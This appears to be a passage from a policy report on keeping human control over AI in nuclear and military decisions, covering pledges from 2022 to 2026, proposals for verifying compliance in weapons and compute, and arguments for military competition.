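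The human-decision rule is the easiest to agree on, because several governments have already made similar statements, but it addresses the least likely danger. The rule on command and control addresses a more likely danger, since two armed forces could break it in a conventional war without intending a nuclear war, but it is the hardest to draft. The ban on uncrewed vehicles is the clearest and would require the most from Russia. Governments could sensibly start with a common statement on human decisions, hold technical talks about attacks on command systems in parallel, and leave the vehicle ban for a successor to New START, where Russia could ask for something in return.

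### The pledges from 2022 to 2026

In a July 2022 working paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch itself to the warnings and assessments that lead up to it.

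The statement by Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 was narrower. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point. They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The pledge on human control covers the decision but not the information behind it, so a leader who simply accepted a machine's recommendation would arguably comply. Still, both governments published the pledge, so neither can easily deny having made it.

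The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025. Its Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not binding.

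The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three. China abstained, and RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, noted that every nuclear-weapon state had abstained or voted against.

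France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the demand even though it was close to their own promise. Some possible reasons are in the text, which covers whole command systems and not only actions critical to a decision, describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and invites governments to report to international forums on what they have done. The American delegation also objected to UN rules on AI more generally. According to the Arms Control Association, it opposed the companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The votes are therefore poor evidence that any of the three wants a machine to launch its missiles, and better evidence that nuclear-armed states do not want other UN members to write the rules.

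War on the Rocks reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and that the Chinese account of their meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control". The most ambitious claim followed their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it rests on what the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview the next day.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both governments believe a person must take part before any "major military operation" begins. The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. The other two might not, since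 one strike is hardly a major operation. All three would presumably cover a nuclear launch, though none mentions nuclear weapons. Being involved is also weaker than being in control, since an officer who starts the software and watches it work is involved.

The official Chinese text is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as a call by Xi, not as an agreement, and the statement does not mention military decisions. Xinhua uses the word "agreed" elsewhere in the account, for a plan to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", where "strategic stability" describes relations in general and not the balance of nuclear forces.

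The United States does not seem to have published a text of the understanding. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he told reporters that the two countries could work together on safeguards, which sounds more like a plan than a settled rule. Bessent may be describing a private conversation accurately, but until both governments publish the same text, the 2024 statement remains the firmest agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear weapons.

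### Russia's position

Horowitz lists France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States as the countries that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. China did so six months later, but Russia seems never to have made a public pledge of this kind.

At the summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Putin, Trump and Xi signed a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summed up the rest as UN reform, more fuel and limits on international courts, a list that did not include AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration's decisions, according to The Korea Times.

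Russia's vote against Resolution 80/23 is weak evidence of its intentions, because France and the United Kingdom voted the same way despite their pledge. Its silence is stronger evidence, but neither shows that Russia intends to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia may want to keep its enemies guessing about Perimeter, or it may fear that a pledge would lead to questions about Poseidon. It has also opposed new rules on military AI in other forums, so its diplomats may be reluctant to make an exception. Or they may be saving the concession until they can get something in return.

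The United States and China could test Russia's willingness to join their sentence of November 2024 by inviting it to endorse the same wording, perhaps in the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen. Endorsing it would not require Russia to change any weapon it is known to have, so the other two would learn something useful from a refusal.

### Why protecting retaliation could help

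Horowitz argues that states confident they can retaliate have less need for dangerous uses of AI. Leaving each side's retaliatory forces alone may therefore be another way to make these rules acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union once did this by treaty.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also barred them from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Limiting defences can make a first strike less attractive, because a missile defence works far better against what remains of a force after such a strike than against the whole force.

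Suppose each of the invented country's 100 mobile launchers carries one warhead, and a rival's surprise attack would destroy 80 of them. Suppose too that the rival has a defence that can stop 15 warheads. It would stop 15 per cent of an all-out first strike by the country, letting 85 warheads through, but 75 per cent of a retaliation with the 20 surviving warheads, letting only five through. Under the crude rule that striking first looks better when *p* > *F*/*W*, the defence lowers the rival's threshold from 20 per cent to 5/85, or about 6 per cent. A defence that would be nearly useless against an all-out attack therefore makes the rival more tempted to strike first.

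The country with the launchers could respond in several ways, some of which would make the AI rules harder to accept. It could build more missiles, put warheads on craft that no missile defence can stop, or plan to launch on warning, which would make it depend on software to recognise an attack quickly.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. When Vladimir Putin presented the Poseidon nuclear torpedo in 2018, he described it and other new weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

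That explanation suited him, so it should not be taken entirely at face value. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, far too few to stop a large Russian retaliation. The two countries also agreed on New START in 2010, eight years after the ABM Treaty ended, so some further limits were still possible. But Russian planners have to consider the defences of the 2040s as well as today's.

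Earlier American administrations designed the national missile defence mainly against a small attack, such as one from North Korea, and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any country. It would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after launch. Nobody knows whether this will work, but China, with its smaller arsenal, has particular reason to worry that it might. Even before the order, the Pentagon expected China to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030.

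Golden Dome is also relevant to the rule about command and control. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so an orbital interceptor may have to fire with little or no time for human approval. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile could probably hit a satellite too, so a rival might fear an automated attack on its warning satellites even if the United States intended no such attack.

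Supporters of missile defence have a good answer to part of this. A small shield could stop a single missile launched by accident, and a president who could stop it would be under less pressure to retaliate. The ABM Treaty allowed a small defence. A new agreement could do the same while capping interceptors or keeping them out of orbit, and in return Russia and China could accept the rules on nuclear AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports Bessent saying the leaders in Shenzhen had a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, so the subject is at least open to discussion. But Trump has made the shield one of his main defence projects, and he is unlikely to trade much of it for a promise about software he cannot inspect.

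### Are the pledges worth anything?

Critics say these pledges forbid something nobody was planning to do, which is probably true of the countries that have made them. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that human control was an important point of agreement between Washington and Beijing, even as both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The pledges cover the final decision to use nuclear weapons and do not slow this integration.

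However, governments change their minds when they are frightened, and a country that came to believe its submarines were trackable might want automated retaliation, which the Soviet Union also wanted. Ruling out a weapon is far easier while no ministry has a budget for it, and a pledge gives officials something to cite if a colleague later proposes building the weapon. These are good reasons to collect pledges now, but they don't justify stopping at pledges.

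"Human control" is also undefined. In Lin's scenario, the leader approves a recommendation that software has produced from the satellite data. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement even though the leader has no way to check the advice.

Better wording could close some of this gap. One clear standard would be that no weapon launches if every person in the chain does nothing. Engineers can test their own systems against that. Another would require that, before anyone tells the leader an attack is under way, at least one officer examine sensor data the AI has not processed. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, which could include a standard of this kind. But an extra check takes time, and a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground may decide it cannot wait. Secure retaliatory forces would again help by easing that fear.

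The most serious objection is that an adversary cannot observe whether a state is keeping its commitment. Satellites cannot show whether a launch order needs a human's approval, and governments will not let a rival inspect their command systems.

Cheating matters less for the human-decision rule than it seems, because a state benefits from keeping the rule even if its rival breaks it. If an automated launch system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, the chance over 30 years is about 3 per cent. If two rivals both have such a system, it is nearly 6 per cent. Either country can roughly halve that risk by keeping humans in charge, even if the other does not. Many states would do so without a pledge, but a frightened government may believe that its rival has already automated and that it must follow. A shared pledge makes that belief somewhat less likely.

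The rule on attacks against command systems has no such advantage. A commander who waits for human approval loses time, and gains nothing if the other side does not wait. After an attack, investigators might identify which country's software was responsible, but they would struggle to prove whether a person had started it. Governments could make their promises more believable by publishing how their forces apply them, as Resolution 80/23 asks. In the United States or France, legislators, journalists and retired officers might then reveal that practice contradicted the published policy. That would be much less likely in Russia or China, so an American planner would have good reason to discount a policy published there.

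## The case for making compliance checkable first

American planners who discount a policy published in Beijing might take it more seriously if someone could check whether China was following it. Verification specialists therefore want governments to work first on ways to check compliance, and on keeping the technology in a form that a later agreement could limit. They do not oppose treaties, but they expect governments to reject or abandon them as long as parties that comply have no protection against cheating.

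*Verification Is Possible*, by the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), argues that without verification, even a government that meant to comply has a reason to keep some banned weapons. If it gave them all up, a rival that had secretly kept its own could use them against it. Treaties face another obstacle in the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, a major point of dispute was whether compliance could be verified. The National Academies studied the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann suspects that opponents sometimes complain about verification to avoid arguing openly against arms control, so better detectors may take away that argument without winning their support.

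States do accept some arms limits they cannot check. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But the need for checks grows with what a state could gain by cheating. An army gains little by secretly keeping expanding bullets, whereas a secret fleet of autonomous weapons might win a battle.

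Checks do not have to catch every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Even that may not be achievable for AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended research to change this. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a treaty could check a system's software, its visible physical features, its behaviour, and the chips that AI needs.

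### Inspecting software, and the update that follows

An inspector with full access to a drone would search its code for any way it could fire without an operator's command. Software inspection suits large, expensive systems that exist in small numbers. In principle it also suits warning networks and launch systems, which outsiders cannot observe, but governments guard that code most closely because revealing enough to prove compliance could also expose military weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but predicts that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy will be large barriers.

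Even full access might not be enough. An engineer can read the rules in an ordinary program, but a machine-learning model consists of a mass of numbers adjusted during training. According to Fujimoto and Benz, no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An inspector could confirm which model a command centre had installed and still not know what it would recommend in a war.

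The central difficulty is that a state could change its weapons' software after an inspection, even if inspectors could read everything. Suppose they confirm on Monday that none of a country's 5,000 drones can fire without a human command. On Tuesday the country could send all 5,000 a new file that removes this restriction without changing how the drones look. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state can do this far faster, and on a far larger scale, than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. A secret missile factory takes years to build, which gives inspectors many chances to find it before it matters, but a software violation can become militarily significant overnight.

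More frequent visits would not solve this, because the owner could keep the forbidden software on a disk, obey the treaty in peacetime, and load the software on the first day of a war. Until then, inspectors could only find signs that someone had developed and tested it. Gubrud and Altmann think such signs would be hard to hide, since powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials. That is reasonable for a swarm that must hunt tanks on its own, but less convincing for a drone that already finds and tracks targets legally and needs only permission to fire. They admit that such a drone might be made autonomous by a switch in its software.

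### Opening only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to make inspections less intrusive. A drone contains many subsystems, for navigation, communications, fuel and so on, and inspectors do not need to see most of them. His proposal has four steps:

1. The parties agree which functions a human must control, such as releasing a weapon.
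2. Engineers put the subsystems for those functions in a "verification zone", which inspectors may examine. Everything else goes into closed "quarantine zones", where inspectors assume that AI is running.
3. Every instruction to the verification zone passes through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts certain commands only from certain sources. It might accept target coordinates from an AI but block an order to fire unless it came from the operator.
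4. Inspectors read the checkpoint's code and confirm that no other wire or program can reach the weapon.

This design is clever because nobody has to understand the AI. Its main drawback is that existing weapons are not built this way. Their subsystems are often closely connected, and adding a checkpoint could slow them down. Mittelsteadt expects armed forces to make the change gradually as they design new systems, and notes that the United States was still carrying out its Chemical Weapons Convention obligations more than twenty years after joining. The checkpoint also cannot show whether the operator thought about the order. If the AI chooses what appears on the screen, the operator may approve whatever it proposes.

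Mittelsteadt would detect later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or make a second file that matches it. Inspectors could therefore approve the code, take away only its hash, and compare it with a newly calculated one on their next visit. A device on the drone could also broadcast the hash regularly, so inspectors would learn of a change much sooner.

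But armed forces also update software for innocent reasons, and fixing a bug changes the hash just as much as adding a forbidden attack mode does. Inspectors would have to repeat the check after every update to the verification zone, which is a good reason to keep the zone small. They would also need to be sure that the device was reading the program in use, not a clean copy the owner had stored for it.

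Another idea is to scramble the code so that inspectors can keep a copy without understanding it. When Mittelsteadt wrote, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought the best examples could be unscrambled in about a day's work. He also suggests monitoring Van Eck radiation, the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run. A sensor would record a drone's normal pattern and report any departure from it. In DARPA-funded experiments, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

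A battlefield is a much harder setting, because ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can all change the pattern. If a sensor on each of the 5,000 drones ran one check a day and wrongly reported a change once in 1,000 checks, inspectors would face about 1,800 false alarms a year, and a cheat could easily dismiss a real alarm as another false one.

### Banning a whole class of drones

A software update cannot change a drone's size, weight or bomb rack. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest limiting features that inspectors can see, whatever software the drone runs. Under this approach, governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people would ban every small armed drone, including those a soldier flies through a camera. Inspectors visiting a base would look for guns, bomb racks and built-in warheads, and any small drone with one would be illegal.

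The military sacrifice would be enormous. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. These weapons are cheap and accurate, and in large numbers they can overwhelm air defences, use up their ammunition, or keep them from protecting anything else. Ukraine would have to give up drones controlled by its soldiers to prevent the use of autonomous ones. It would be hard to persuade any army in the middle of such a war to agree to this.

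Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification but that it is too late for one, since about 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft. Small armed drones are also easy to improvise. Someone can make one by attaching a grenade to a civilian drone, without a weapons factory or stockpile that an inspector could find. Banning a whole class of weapon is much more promising for large military craft that few countries own and civilians do not use, such as an uncrewed submarine big enough to carry a nuclear weapon.

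A less burdensome rule would ban specialised AI chips in armed drones, which inspectors could check by opening the case. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Finding one is weaker evidence of autonomy, because a drone whose pilot picks the target may use the same chip to steer the final approach. Mittelsteadt is less sure that a missing chip rules out autonomy, since an ordinary processor may be enough to run a small autonomous drone. He seems to be right, as Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who built autonomous paintball guns at home. The check would work better on large, fast aircraft, which need more computing power.

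### Judging machines by their behaviour

Countries can check compliance with some rules without inspections. If two navies agree to keep their uncrewed vessels 1,000 metres apart, each can check with its own radar and cameras. Rules like this suit ships and aircraft that meet in the open. They are useless for AI in nuclear command and control, because a rival cannot observe it. A software update can also change how a vessel behaves, so a year of compliance is weak evidence of what it will do in a war.

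Investigators can also look for signs of autonomy after an attack. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adjusting together to an unexpected event. Wreckage may contain flight logs, and a drone with no means of receiving commands probably acted alone. But large numbers of drones can also fly routes that people programmed in advance, and the most sophisticated military models may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have such technology.

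### Sealed records of who authorised an attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. They would instead have its owner prove afterwards that a person ordered each attack. The scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, would work like this:

1. The operator and the commander identify themselves, perhaps with physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
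2. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. The owner keeps this record secret.
3. When the operator orders the attack, a "glass box", a recorder whose design all parties know, stores a hash of the record and the time.
4. The control station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
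5. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. They reveal nothing about the operation.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the full record of an attack, which it has chosen at random or because of a complaint. It calculates the hash again. If the two match, nobody has altered the record, and the times should show that the command came before the shot.

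Checking even a small random sample of records can expose widespread falsification. If the organisation examined 1 per cent of recorded attacks, and a state had recorded 300 autonomous ones as if a person had ordered them, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The obvious way to cheat is to leave the attack out of the system. Inspectors would then depend on witnesses or wreckage to discover an attack that had no hash. The scheme is therefore better at confirming compliance than at detecting cheating. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that the risk of exposure, along with inspections and intelligence, would be enough to deter cheating. That may be true of a government that cares about its reputation, but one that fears defeat will worry less about being exposed later.

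The record would show that someone gave an order, but not whether that person exercised judgement. Video could, however, reveal that an operator had only three seconds to decide. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves as they attack send their data back first, but jamming might prevent this. The delay makes the scheme unsuitable for a nuclear crisis, when leaders need to know within minutes whether an attack was deliberate. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures.

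### Checking how states train large models

Scharre and Lamberth's remaining option is to restrict compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to check projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were used as their owners declared, and that nobody had hidden others. They could draw on security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

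The owner of an AI model could prove how the model was trained without handing it over. The owner would give records of the training to a small computing centre that both sides guard. The centre would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and check that the results matched. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the main data centre had done. If the meters indicated 100 units and the declared work needed only 70, the owner would have to explain the other 30. A dishonest owner might try to design false data or code that passed the checks. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

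The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks AI gives inspectors almost nothing to inspect. He writes that a data centre training a fairly large language model looks the same from the outside as one forecasting the weather, and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He is right on both points, but Baker and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from inside data centres, with the owner's cooperation. His objection therefore applies most to small or secret projects and less to the largest ones, which need too many chips to hide easily.

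Some of the necessary hardware already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 chip, which carries secret keys from the factory, starts only with approved low-level software, and can send an outsider a signed report of its state. *EnclaveX* (2026) used similar features on the newer H200 to run AI models in a protected environment and reports negligible loss of speed. Companies want these features so that they can process private data on someone else's computers. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the protection is not designed to withstand a physical attack, so customers have to trust the data centre's operator to guard the hardware. This is a problem for a treaty, because the suspected cheat would own the computers.

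Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a design for AI chips whose owners are not trusted. Engineers would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor would monitor the chip's work and produce signed statements, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. In a stricter version, it would also block forbidden work.

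China would have good reason to suspect an American processor of containing a back door, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise this to 95 per cent.

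### Checking a weapon that runs on a small chip

Checking how a state trained a model does not show where the state later used it. Training a large model may take thousands of chips and several months, but a drone can run a much smaller model on one onboard chip. An inspector with full knowledge of a country's data centres may therefore not know what software its drones carry.

Aarne and Petrie consider putting guarantee processors in drones to show that a person must approve an attack, but they call the idea "quite speculative". Someone would first have to turn the treaty's rules into something a chip could check. The owner could also replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war began. This is a milder form of the software-update problem, because technicians might need weeks to change the chips in 5,000 drones, which would give inspectors or intelligence agencies some chance of noticing.

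Limits on compute suit AI that needs a lot of it, such as the large language models that might advise commanders. Fujimoto and Benz propose compute limits only for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger there than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. There are reasons to doubt it. The Harpy hunts radars with very little AI, and a missile-warning program might need only a modest model but could still help start a nuclear war.

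The technical proposals were at very different stages by 2026:

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | A design on paper | Weapons with a separate, inspectable firing system |
| Hashes of weapon software | Hashing, in wide use elsewhere | A device on the weapon that both sides trust |
| Radiation monitoring | Successful experiments in detecting malicious software | A sensor that works on a weapon in the field |
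| Authorisation records | Recordings that armed forces already make of remote attacks | Glass boxes, which Altmann said in 2024 still needed development and testing |
| Signed reports from AI chips | Commercial products from Nvidia | Protection against an owner who tampers with the chip |
| Guarantee processors | Designs, and some components that companies use for other purposes | A version that rival states trust |
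| Joint control over starting a training run | Proposals, but no prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Answers to basic questions, such as who holds the keys |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Methods with precedents, which states could use soon | Evidence of how well they would work |

Signed reports from AI chips are the technical tool closest to practical use, but they apply mainly to data centres. For weapons, governments have more to gain from cheap research now. They could build glass boxes and pay experts to defeat them, or require new drones to have a separate firing system. Rivals could test the equipment together, much as Britain and Norway practised checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads. None of this requires a treaty, and negotiators would learn from the results which promises they could check.

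### Export controls and the chance of later limits

Keeping the technology controllable also means keeping the number of chip producers small, so that a later agreement needs fewer parties and inspectors have fewer factories to watch. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which the United States cut off from advanced chips made in Taiwan in 2020 by restricting the use of the American equipment that made them. But a country that loses access to chips has more reason to make its own, and its factories may then be outside any system of control.

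Recent evidence gives each side only limited support. In 2025 Baker and colleagues noted that the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which suggests the American government still thought it controlled something its rivals needed. At the 2024 talks on AI, China asked the United States to lift its controls, which suggests the same. On the other side, Koonin wrote in June 2026 that countries have evaded export controls by routing goods through third countries and developing their own technology. But he was describing earlier controls in general and gave no figures for AI chips.

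Neither point shows how the controls have affected Chinese production. Measuring their effect would require knowing how many advanced chips China would be making if the United States had never imposed them. Even a large increase in production would not prove that the controls caused it, because China had other reasons to want its own industry. The case for export controls as a route to arms control is therefore plausible but unproven.

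Export controls also conflict with the rest of the verification plan. If China makes its own chips, it decides whether they contain a guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how customers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries. American companies could then sell more chips, and Washington could still guard against military uses. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would stop working if they were moved from an approved location or if a trusted authority did not renew their licence. Beijing would probably not want to depend on chips that Washington could switch off. It might accept a jointly designed device that only reported how the chips were used, but the United States would then have to supply a rival with hardware it now withholds.

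## The case for putting military competition first

Supporters of military competition want their own country to stay ahead in military AI and doubt that a treaty would hold a rival back. They would rather keep advanced chips from China than sell them with a device that reports how they are used. Some reject arms control altogether, while others expect strength to bring it about. American policy in 2026 is close to putting military competition first. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

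### Why sceptics would not sign

A government that signs a ban has to estimate what it is giving up. This is very hard with AI, because armed forces have only begun to use it and its military value could turn out to be modest or decisive. Sceptics therefore want governments to remain free to develop AI-enabled weapons. Advocates of a treaty see the same uncertainty as a reason to sign early, since armies find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. The sceptics are more convincing about weapons that might win a war, while the advocates have the better argument about weapons that look marginal, such as uncrewed nuclear bombers.

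AI is also a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, which makes states unlikely to ban it, according to Péczeli (2024) in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*. She also points out that inspectors cannot count AI capabilities as they count warheads. Sceptics add that rivals would cheat, so a ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. Péczeli, who works at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, accepts much of this but still favours limits on the most destabilising uses. She expects informal commitments to suit AI better than treaties because governments can agree on them faster and revise them more easily.

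The United States and Russia also argue that existing law is enough. According to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, the United States said in its paper for November's conference in Geneva that governments can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it. The United States added that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians.

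Russia made a similar claim about civilians in a 2019 paper for the Geneva experts, arguing that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately than people. In November, it went further than the United States. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia objected even to the word "negotiate" and that the head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

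The claim that better aim will protect civilians is plausible for an army that wants to spare them, but not for an attacker who is careless or means to hit them. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Only some of those drones were even partly autonomous, so the figure does not measure how autonomy affects civilians.

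Existing law also does little for strategic stability. A state can track its rival's missile launchers, or rely on a warning system prone to false alarms, without breaking the law of war.

### What recent wars show about autonomous targeting

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure shows the value of drones but is weak evidence about autonomy, because it includes drones that a person flies all the way to the target.

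The evidence is better for software that steers a drone's final approach. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that AI takes control of many drones in the war for the last 500 metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Results must vary with jamming and the type of drone, but even half that improvement would make the software very hard to give up.

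Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 matters more for nuclear stability. Ukrainian agents had smuggled drones into Russia in lorries, and the drones hit bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Videos and satellite images confirm that the attack destroyed several bombers. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal, but there seems to be no independent confirmation.

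Nobody has confirmed that machines are choosing which people to kill. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a November 2026 report that experts had no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, said the same week that "killer robots are already here", according to Antena 3. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radars on its own for decades, so the experts presumably meant weapons that select people.

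AI also helps commanders choose targets. Antena 3 reports that American forces, which used AI-based targeting systems in the war against Iran, struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. This suggests that AI can help an army attack quickly, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets or whether hitting so many brought victory closer.

The sceptics are therefore right that some autonomy is already valuable, but this doesn't show that armies need every kind. Ukraine, which has as much experience of drone warfare as any country, was among the states that told the Geneva conference they supported a new protocol or were open to one. It could keep software that steers a drone towards a target its pilot has chosen and still accept a ban on weapons that choose people as targets.

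### Directive 3000.09

Sceptics would rely on national rules. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. One purpose of the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to make failures less likely and less harmful.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each target. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the weapon enters service. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again after software changes. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area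 its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

President Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, and the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still lists January 2023 as the latest update. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

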